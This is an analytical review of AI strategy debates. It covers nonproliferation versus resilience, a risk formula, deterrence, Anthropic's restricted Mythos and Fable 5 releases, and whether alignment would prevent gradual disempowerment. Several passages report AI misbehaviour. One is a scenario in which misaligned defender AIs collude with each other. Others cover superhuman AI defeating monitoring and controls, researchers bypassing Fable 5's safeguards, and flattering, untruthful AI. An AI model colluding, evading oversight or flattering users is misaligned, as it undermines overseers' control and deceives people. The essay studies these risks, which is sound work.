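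*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026), a summary for Fudan University, highlights the claim that neither the United States nor China wants to lose its ability to determine its own future. That shared interest could support a treaty against uncontrolled AI, but a government that used AI to rule without needing its people might stay independent while its citizens lost control over their own future. Two governments could therefore honour an agreement to protect each other's agency and still allow gradual disempowerment at home.

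### Agreement without shared reasons

In constitutional law, an "incompletely theorized agreement" is one in which people support the same rule but disagree about why it is right. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend such agreements to AI researchers who disagree about whether present or long-term dangers matter more. They think the approach suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon, and they give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example. The idea resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with incompatible moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice.

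Stix and Maas use the history of arms control to show why this can work. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences largely agreed on concrete policy goals. They won over American officials and built links with Soviet scientists, which helped lead to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. For AI, Stix and Maas suggest rules against AI-generated disinformation and limits on tools that let authorities shape what citizens believe. People who worry about present-day surveillance can support those limits, and so can people who fear that a future government could use those tools to make its values permanent.

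Stix and Maas discuss several weaknesses of such agreements. They can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has settled how far the agreement extends. Acting early on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. And people may agree only on a principle too vague to guide action, such as "responsible AI". "Diffusion is generally good" and "meaningful agency" both risk becoming principles of this kind. The rule about critical systems is more specific, and *AI 2027* at least says when it might stop supporting that rule.

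Even when both sides support a policy and understand it, their disagreements tend to return when someone has to interpret or pay for it. Suppose a government requires independent audits and hires 100 auditors. Someone worried about takeover would have them test whether models deceive their developers, while someone worried about gradual disempowerment would send them to banks and ministries to find out how often staff overrule an AI's advice.

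### Does one concern crowd out the other?

An agreement would also be harder to maintain if attention to one danger reduced attention to the other. Critics of the takeover argument often claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this claim as the "distraction argument". In this argument, talk of extinction is distracting because it increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate public debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future.

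Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the surge in investment better than warnings about extinction do. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have also long influenced policy, and they usually played risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning a model's training data, which may do little to reduce existential risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not all neutral in this dispute.

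*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a more direct test, using three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American. Each participant saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

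The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant |
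| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant (second) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42, borderline (second) | +0.11, not significant |

The table shows significance after Hoes and Gilardi's correction for the many hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted P = 0.051). It didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

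These results make it unlikely that reading about extinction causes people to stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether work on extinction takes money and time away from those harms. A parliamentary committee that can hold ten hearings a year may have to drop one on employment to hold one on rogue AI, even if its members have become more worried about both. The immediate harms in the study also differ from gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential risk.

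People can care about both dangers and still find one more motivating. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The 18 messages were split evenly among six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The method can't show that one theme crowds out another, since participants had to reject some messages to choose others.

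Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules. Anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. But they warn that the pressure could produce only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. A regulator that hires experts to test whether chatbots harm children can later ask them to look for deception, whereas an age limit creates no such expertise.

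### Data centres on the ballot

Local concerns can lead voters to support measures that resemble precautions against takeover. On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The measures that passed included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Voters also rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers or expressed support for them.

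Someone who fears an AI takeover might welcome these votes against data centres, since companies need large data centres to train the most capable models. The voters mostly had other reasons. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), a Florida organiser says people almost always raised utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Monterey Park, California, had earlier voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centres. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* lists the aims as protecting air, drinking water and public health and avoiding higher utility rates.

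These aims produce limits that are poorly suited to controlling dangerous AI. Four Ohio cities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. If each AI chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, a 24-megawatt centre could hold 16,000 chips. The cities would allow that centre even if its owner were training a dangerous model, but would forbid a larger one that only stored photographs. A company can also build in the next county, which protects the first city's water without reducing the world's computing power.

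Local bans on data centres could even obstruct a precaution against takeover. Plan A needs sites for its jointly inspected data centres, so a town that refused one because of its noise and water use would make the agreement slightly harder to carry out.

The bans do little to slow gradual disempowerment directly, since an accounting firm in a town without data centres can still replace its staff with AI that runs elsewhere. But the votes are an example of the resistance that Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out. According to Mahoney, citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures, and environmental campaigners want a real say in what companies build near them. Someone worried about disempowerment could value people having that say, regardless of how the votes turned out.

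The coalition would be easy to split. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a rule requiring developers of very large data centres to offer the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. If a company went further and promised quiet cooling, recycled water and its own power supply, many residents might drop their objections, and their allies who feared an AI takeover would have gained nothing.

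## Should powerful AI be restricted to a few or defended against by everyone?

People who agree on audits and transparency can still disagree about who should have powerful AI. One approach is nonproliferation, or limiting how many actors can build or use a dangerous capability. Another is resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever holds the capability. Governments can often pursue both, for example by licensing AI companies and helping hospitals secure their computers. The two approaches conflict when a policy changes how many people hold powerful AI. Restricting it to fewer people reduces the chances that one of them will cause a catastrophe, but makes it easier for those few to dominate everyone else.

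### Counting the holders

The case for restriction is partly arithmetic. Suppose n organisations hold an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Over some period, each has an independent chance p of causing one, whether through malice, an accident or loss of control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder of a powerful AI system independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 4.9% with 5 holders and 39.5% with 50. When anyone can download a system, the number of holders may be far larger. With a million holders, a one-in-a-million chance each gives a total chance of about 63%.

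The same formula also supports resilience, because a government can try to lower p instead of n. Suppose better defences stop nine out of ten would-be catastrophes:

| Chance per holder | 5 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Cutting the number of holders of powerful AI to a tenth reduces the total risk by almost exactly as much as cutting the risk from each holder to a tenth. The choice between them depends on which is easier to achieve and what other effects each would have.

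The formula leaves out the danger that the holders themselves will use AI to take permanent control. If c is the chance of that, and it is independent of the other risks, the total becomes

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − c)

Suppose 50 actors hold powerful AI, each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe (p), and the risk from concentrated power (c) is 5%. Reducing the number of holders to 5 lowers the total risk unless it raises c above about 40%. If p is only 0.1%, the same reduction raises the total risk once c exceeds about 9%. People who trust society's defences to keep p low therefore have more reason to worry about concentrated power.

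Neither p nor c is known, and p probably depends on n. Fifty competitors might take more risks than five, or they might catch one another's mistakes. Holders that rely on the same safety method would tend to fail together, which would bring the chance of at least one catastrophe below 39.5%.

### The case for resilience

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor urge governments to reject nonproliferation and build their strategy around resilience. They oppose policies such as requiring licences to build or distribute powerful AI and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

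Those who favour broad defence doubt that governments could restrict powerful AI to a few developers for long. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a wealthy state can easily afford to train a leading model. As training becomes cheaper, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres, and criminals can ignore licensing rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society brittle, even if the restrictions could be enforced. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone then leaked a restricted model, society would be poorly prepared because it had relied on the restriction and neglected its other defences. Restriction would also limit the deep access that safety research needs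 to researchers at those few companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead place defences where an attack has to happen. Email filters and secure browsers stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Controls on dangerous biological materials work against terrorists who use AI and those who don't.

Someone who fears an AI takeover could accept most of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, and the *AI 2027* team later endorsed much of it in the joint Asterisk essay. The conflict is over a smaller group of measures, such as promoting competition through open models, making AI widely available to defenders, and dividing authority among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

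They compare their concerns with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk but think that harms such as inequality and democratic decline, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential. Someone who fully accepts Kasirzadeh's argument would have even more reason than they do to avoid concentrating power.

### What enforcement might require

The writer Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

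They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but an attacker doesn't need to reorganise anything. Safety therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It has been at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To widen that gap, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction to say in advance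 where they would stop.

Supporters of a treaty on superintelligence would reply that advanced chips are a bottleneck, since only a few factories can make them. Both sides have a point, because training a leading model takes far more chips than running an existing one. Chip controls can therefore delay the next dangerous model much better than they can contain one that people have already copied.

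Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. The example favours their side, since encryption is mainly a defensive tool. They also mention dynamite, whose use by terrorists led Americans to accept more government surveillance.

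Software testing is a closer comparison for AI that finds security flaws. For years, free automated tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained a lot from them, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The arrival of the internet was less smooth, and for a time even 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similarly difficult period with AI, especially for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They want public money spent on testing these organisations' defences and rewarding people who report flaws.

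Narayanan and Kapoor's programme has its own practical weakness, because it needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to act. They admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this well, and suspect this is partly why controls on a few companies look attractive. But a government that can't help its hospitals install security updates may also struggle to run a licensing system.

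They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time, so the practical disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Much of their argument is compatible with a six-month restriction that comes with money for hospitals, but not with one meant to keep a capability out of most people's hands indefinitely.

### Superhuman adversaries

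*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, replies to the original essay, not to the answer to Thompson. The group agrees that monitoring and other ordinary controls can work while AI is close to human level, and that they would provide valuable time. But it thinks these controls would fail against a superhuman adversary.

The group borrows computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you from most criminals, but no password will help if Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, is determined to get you. A society that defends itself with AI needs to know whether that AI is working for it or against it, just as governments that face foreign intelligence services try to make sure their own employees aren't spies.

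Making AI widely available to defenders doesn't help if their systems are misaligned too. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China use misaligned AI systems to defend against each other, but the systems make a deal instead. In the holders formula, alignment failure would be a common cause that raises p for everyone, including the defenders.

The joke assumes that the adversary can beat any ordinary defence, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the worry about deceptive AI by saying that defenders can examine a system's internal workings and add protections outside it, such as financial controls. The AI Futures Project expects AI to become capable enough to defeat such measures. Nobody can directly test whether an AI that capable would defeat them before one exists.

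The group also doubts that dispersing AI helps society respond to emergencies. After an attack, a government could tighten sanctions on a terrorist group more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. Having many suppliers can limit the damage when one fails, but it can also make a coordinated response harder. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about brittleness covers only the first effect.

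In its reply, the group says it would focus on the leading companies and on treaties, such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, because it expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open-source AI does. It argues that these measures would reduce both misalignment and the concentration of power. It does not recommend banning open-source AI while leaving companies alone.

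Allowing only five companies to build a superintelligence would still leave five holders. If nobody is allowed to build one, the formula gives a risk of zero as long as everybody complies. A limit that applies to everyone therefore avoids much of the conflict over who should have the technology, though whoever enforced it would gain considerable power. The group also mentions treaties that would restrict chips for "rogue states", which would still divide countries into holders and non-holders.

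### Shifted burdens

Broad disruption is another reason to strengthen the state, since governments can tax AI companies and support people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can lead to a "shifted burden", in which people repair one institution by depending more on another that is also becoming less responsive to them.

Suppose a worker pays $12,000 a year in tax on her salary. The government needs that money, so it has a reason to keep workers like her productive and cooperative. AI then takes her job, and the government pays her $25,000 a year from its taxes on AI companies. This meets her immediate need for income, but she no longer contributes anything the government needs, and the government can threaten to stop paying her. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as people losing their economic influence over the state while it gains economic leverage over them.

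The same thing can happen in culture. A government might regulate AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, but the regulator would then have more power over what citizens read about the government itself.

Nonproliferation could leave citizens with even less power over the state. A state that licensed every powerful AI system, got most of its revenue from the licence holders and paid most people's incomes would have little to fear from its citizens. Giving people shares in AI companies instead of annual payments might make them less dependent on the state, but they would still need it to enforce their ownership.

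Wide access doesn't solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that debates about AI and power often focus on a small group gaining control, but that people could also lose power to AI systems as a whole. Thousands of companies competing with open models might replace their workers faster than five licensed companies would. Gradual disempowerment doesn't settle the question of access, because fear of an unaccountable state is a reason to spread AI widely, while fear of rapid replacement may be a reason not to.

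### An older dispute about surveillance

Before the current AI boom, philosophers were already debating whether safety might require a much more powerful state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

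Bostrom imagines a world in which physicists found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. Billions of people could then destroy a city, and even if almost none of them wanted to, a few would. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have widely different motives. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

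Bostrom considers four kinds of protection: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger policing and effective global governance. His extreme example of policing is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that continuously records video and sound. AI would screen the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He discusses the danger that such a system could support tyranny, and he doesn't conclude that governments should build it now. But he thinks the possibility of a black ball gives some reason to want stronger policing and global governance.

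In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that such remedies are dangerous. A surveillance system that could stop every terrorist could also stop every dissident, and it might help a dictatorship last indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe as Bostrom himself understands the term. Cremer and Kemp also object to treating dangerous technologies as inevitable, since societies might choose not to develop them. They want a wider and more democratic group to make such choices.

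Their objection is strongest when the dangerous step is expensive and easy to see. Governments could prevent a very large AI training run by inspecting data centres, without recording anyone's private life. The objection is weaker for a cheap technology that someone discovers by accident, as in Bostrom's nuclear example.

Powerful AI may be easier to restrict at first than later. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 100 in less than seven years. An agency that began by inspecting a few large sites would then have to search ordinary office buildings, and the case for nonproliferation would look more like Bostrom's case for surveillance. Even supporters of nonproliferation therefore have a reason to use the early years to build other defences.

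### Combining restriction with deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a way to try to avoid both the uncontrolled spread of dangerous AI and domination by one country. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, while the great powers would deter one another from seeking a monopoly.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to building a superintelligence that would give it control over the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on a training run and, if these failed, attack the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. Governments would also track advanced chips somewhat as they track nuclear material, companies would protect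 their model weights from theft, and developers would add safeguards against misuse. The strategy also calls for countries to remain competitive, for example by making more of their own chips.

In the formula's terms, it aims to keep n low without letting c rise. It addresses domination by one state better than simple restriction does. But it doesn't protect citizens from their own governments, so it leaves the shifted burden in place. Two great powers could deter each other while both replaced their workers, soldiers and officials with AI.

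Deterrence also requires rivals to recognise a dangerous project in time and to distinguish it from ordinary research. A breakthrough in algorithms might give them little warning and no obvious target. If the chance of a mistaken attack were 2% a year, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 18%. Plan A uses a similar threat, since each government could destroy the other's new computing power, but it adds an agreement and joint inspections that should make mistakes less likely.

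### Claude Mythos and its two-tier release

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The restriction was meant to help build resilience by letting organisations responsible for important software fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

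Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs, so the true share was probably higher. Still, a head start helps defenders much less if they can't fix the flaws they find.

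Meanwhile, business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already generally available, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these customers were mostly fixing their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers, so the comparison doesn't show that the weaker model was better. The customers' fixes support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that ordinary organisations can strengthen their defences with widely available tools.

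The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The company says that publishing details before users install fixes would help attackers. It also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the models. If Schneier is right, early access gave defenders little they couldn't have got from other tools.

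On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, so exclusive access lasted only about two months. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or appears to be part of an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected defenders received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

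The holders formula doesn't capture this arrangement well, because people can use Fable 5 without possessing it. The company can refuse some requests, look for misuse and cut off access. That makes wide use less risky than releasing the weights publicly, but it leaves one company deciding what millions of people may ask and which defenders get the full model.

On 12 June the American government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find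 the same flaws.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

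Both sides can cite this episode. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that reliance on a few suppliers creates single points of failure, and here one government order took a security tool away from the defenders it was meant for. People worried about takeover can take encouragement from how quickly a government got a powerful model withdrawn, since nobody could have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

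The two tiers were still in place in September, when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available and Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners. The case shows that a company can briefly hold back a dangerous ability and then release most of a model's other abilities widely. The number of attacks this prevented is unknown, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos in April. The case also provides little evidence about the risk of a takeover by the model itself, since limits on customers don't control a misaligned system inside the developer's own data centre.

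### Removing dangerous skills from open models

A developer could also try to make an open model less dangerous instead of limiting who can have it, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 80% with this precaution but would have scored 90% without it.

The score then rises by 50 percentage points instead of 60, so removing the material cancels only a sixth of the increase. The precaution still helps a little, since the model fails 20% of the test instead of 10%.

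A dangerous skill might survive in this way because it draws on general abilities that the developer wants to improve. Similarly, Anthropic did not explicitly train its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, yet they did this better than specialised protein models. Someone might also restore the missing skills with further training, and the developer could not withdraw the copies already in circulation.

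Narayanan and Kapoor count removing a model's dual-use abilities, which can help or harm, as a form of nonproliferation even when the model is open. Their concern about nonproliferation applies here because a small company testing its own network may need the same abilities as an attacker. An open model without those abilities would still spread general capability widely, but it would be a weaker tool for defenders.

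### How much can good security practice do?

Organisations can also protect themselves in ways that don't depend on a particular flaw being fixed in time. In its May update, Anthropic recommends basic precautions set out by bodies such as the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. These precautions include safer default settings, detailed logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

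Such precautions support the case for resilience, because an organisation can adopt them no matter who holds the most capable model. But Anthropic acknowledges that the advice isn't new and still sees an urgent need for as many organisations as possible to improve their defences, so publishing good advice is evidently not enough to make everyone follow it.

The number of attacks also matters. If good practice stops 95% of attacks, an organisation that adopts it will suffer as many successful attacks as before once attackers try twenty times as often. Most organisations can survive those attacks by restoring their files from backups and fixing the flaw. Stopping 95% of attacks would be far from enough against an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence, where a single failure could be permanent.

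Governments therefore have good reason to spend money now on software updates, backups and staff for hospitals and other poorly defended organisations. That doesn't settle whether they should let the public download a model that could design a new pathogen, because computer security would not contain the pathogen.

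## Would solving alignment remove the broad danger as well?

If aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment as well as a takeover, someone who fears both can put most of their effort into alignment research. If it wouldn't, work on taxes, courts and elections needs separate funding. Researchers still disagree about whether it would, partly because "solving alignment" can mean at least three things.

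### Three meanings of "solved"

Developer alignment, the least demanding kind, requires an AI to do what the company that built it wants. User alignment requires an AI to serve the real interests of the person using it, including interests that person neglects. Humanity alignment requires an AI to serve humanity as a whole.

Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot to keep subscribers talking, and one lonely subscriber spends six hours a day with it. The chatbot is doing what its developer wants. A chatbot aligned with him instead would encourage him to see his friends, even if he then cancelled his subscription. It might also help him outbid a poorer family for a flat, which is good for him but not necessarily for humanity.

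*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as relative to an AI's principals, the people or organisations it acts for. On this view, we learn little from the claim that an AI is aligned unless we know who its principals are.

Making all of humanity the principal is difficult because people disagree about what is good. AI can also change the values people use to judge it, which Großmann (2026) calls "performative target shift" in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If years of contact with AI made people more willing to be governed by it, an AI that took power with their approval would satisfy their new values but not their old ones.

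| Meaning of "solved" | Takeover by misaligned AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alignment | Largely prevented, though a developer could use AI to seize power | Disputed, since companies and states could still stop needing people |
| User alignment | Largely prevented | Disputed, since users could still compete in ways that cost them all control |
| Humanity alignment | Prevented | Prevented, almost by definition |

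Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the last row. He agrees that if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, the convincing versions of his argument depend on misalignment or on power concentrating in a few people. He disagrees if "aligned" has its more usual meaning, that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, so the dispute is about developer and user alignment.

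### Davidson's case that people would keep control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is a useful "lens" on misalignment and the concentration of power, but not an important separate risk. He examines the economy, culture and the state in turn.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence along with their wages. Davidson replies that people would still own capital, such as companies and data centres, and could have superhuman AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do, competition from newly built computers might push those wages down to what the systems cost to run. If AI still earned more than that, governments could tax over half of it and give the money to people.

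People with money would also decide which films, news services and companions succeed, even if AI made them all. Davidson expects some products to exploit people's weaknesses, but he thinks the victims would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy people who were flourishing.

As for the state, he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of the top AI companies could lose power. With aligned AI, they could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their policies would lead. There are only dozens of these people, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so he expects them to cooperate before they all lose control.

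Davidson acknowledges that none of this protects everyone else. If ten of the 100 people on an island own all the machines, humans can still receive 100% of the island's income while the other 90 people get nothing.

Davidson guesses that all humans being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. His estimate comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper.

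Even if Davidson is right, a funder shouldn't spend everything on alignment. Suppose misalignment and extreme power concentration each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, universal disempowerment despite alignment has a 1% chance, and only one of the three can happen. Perfect alignment would remove 10 percentage points of risk and leave 11, nearly all from concentrated power. Reducing that risk would take stronger checks on governments and companies, and Kulveit and colleagues' proposals to strengthen democracy could also help. Davidson's argument therefore makes the two portfolios more alike, but not identical.

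He thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is mildly misaligned, meaning it doesn't seek power but also doesn't fully serve people or tell them the truth. He doubts this condition would last, because companies could have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. Systems aligned enough to help would keep improving alignment, while systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work would pose the ordinary danger of a takeover. He concedes that mild misalignment might persist anyway.

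Davidson also tries to argue against his own view. In his opposing scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI but stop selling it because customers prefer flattery and honest answers embarrass them. Governments want AI that justifies what they are already doing. Eventually even the companies' owners and staff have no truthful AI, and nobody receives a warning. A few people might keep truthful systems, but they control less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose any vote on how to use the rest.

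In this story, companies could align AI with its users but choose not to. Davidson found it more convincing than he expected. He still doubts the risk is large, because AI has to be truthful about anything customers can check, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects.

### AI that answers to institutions

Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned with its user and developer, because people will voluntarily give it more and more power.

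Kulveit's main reply to Davidson is that AI will mostly be aligned with institutions, not with the people nominally in charge of them. A chief executive or prime minister spends much of the day serving the organisation's needs, and may lose office if they stop. If the American government's AI is aligned with the state, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving decisions they don't really make. If it is aligned with the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

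His example of formal power without real power is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Kings once had a large say in what its predecessors collected and how the money was spent. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in either.

A critic objects that English kings didn't lose their power through gradual, unnoticed change. Parliament's side fought Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to others. The critic thinks this looks more like the usual takeover story, in which some rulers lose by force and the rest surrender. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is weaker evidence that rulers lose power without noticing.

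Kulveit also points out that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson answers that they already depend on one. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf compares a population living on investments to a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living.

Davidson suggests the state could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the interest. At a 5% return, $500,000 would provide $25,000 a year without further payments from the state. That would make people less dependent on each year's budget, though not on the state itself.

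### Wants and bargains

Davidson's argument about culture assumes that people know what they want and spend money to get it. Kulveit replies that culture largely creates those wants, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. His example is anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with little money, who he thinks influence American readers, including one more than ten million times as rich as they are. Davidson answers that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture. Ownership is a weak safeguard if the owners mainly want attention, since they can get rich from a popular idea without checking whether it is good for anyone.

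A commenter makes a better case for optimism, using the court of Louis XVI as an example. Courtiers read Voltaire despite his hostility to their privileges, partly because few writers on their own side were as witty. AI could make witty writing plentiful on every side. Even if 99% of AI-written content favoured giving power to AI, the other 1% might be just as entertaining, so people could choose the message they preferred. This argument works only if people like hearing that they should keep control.

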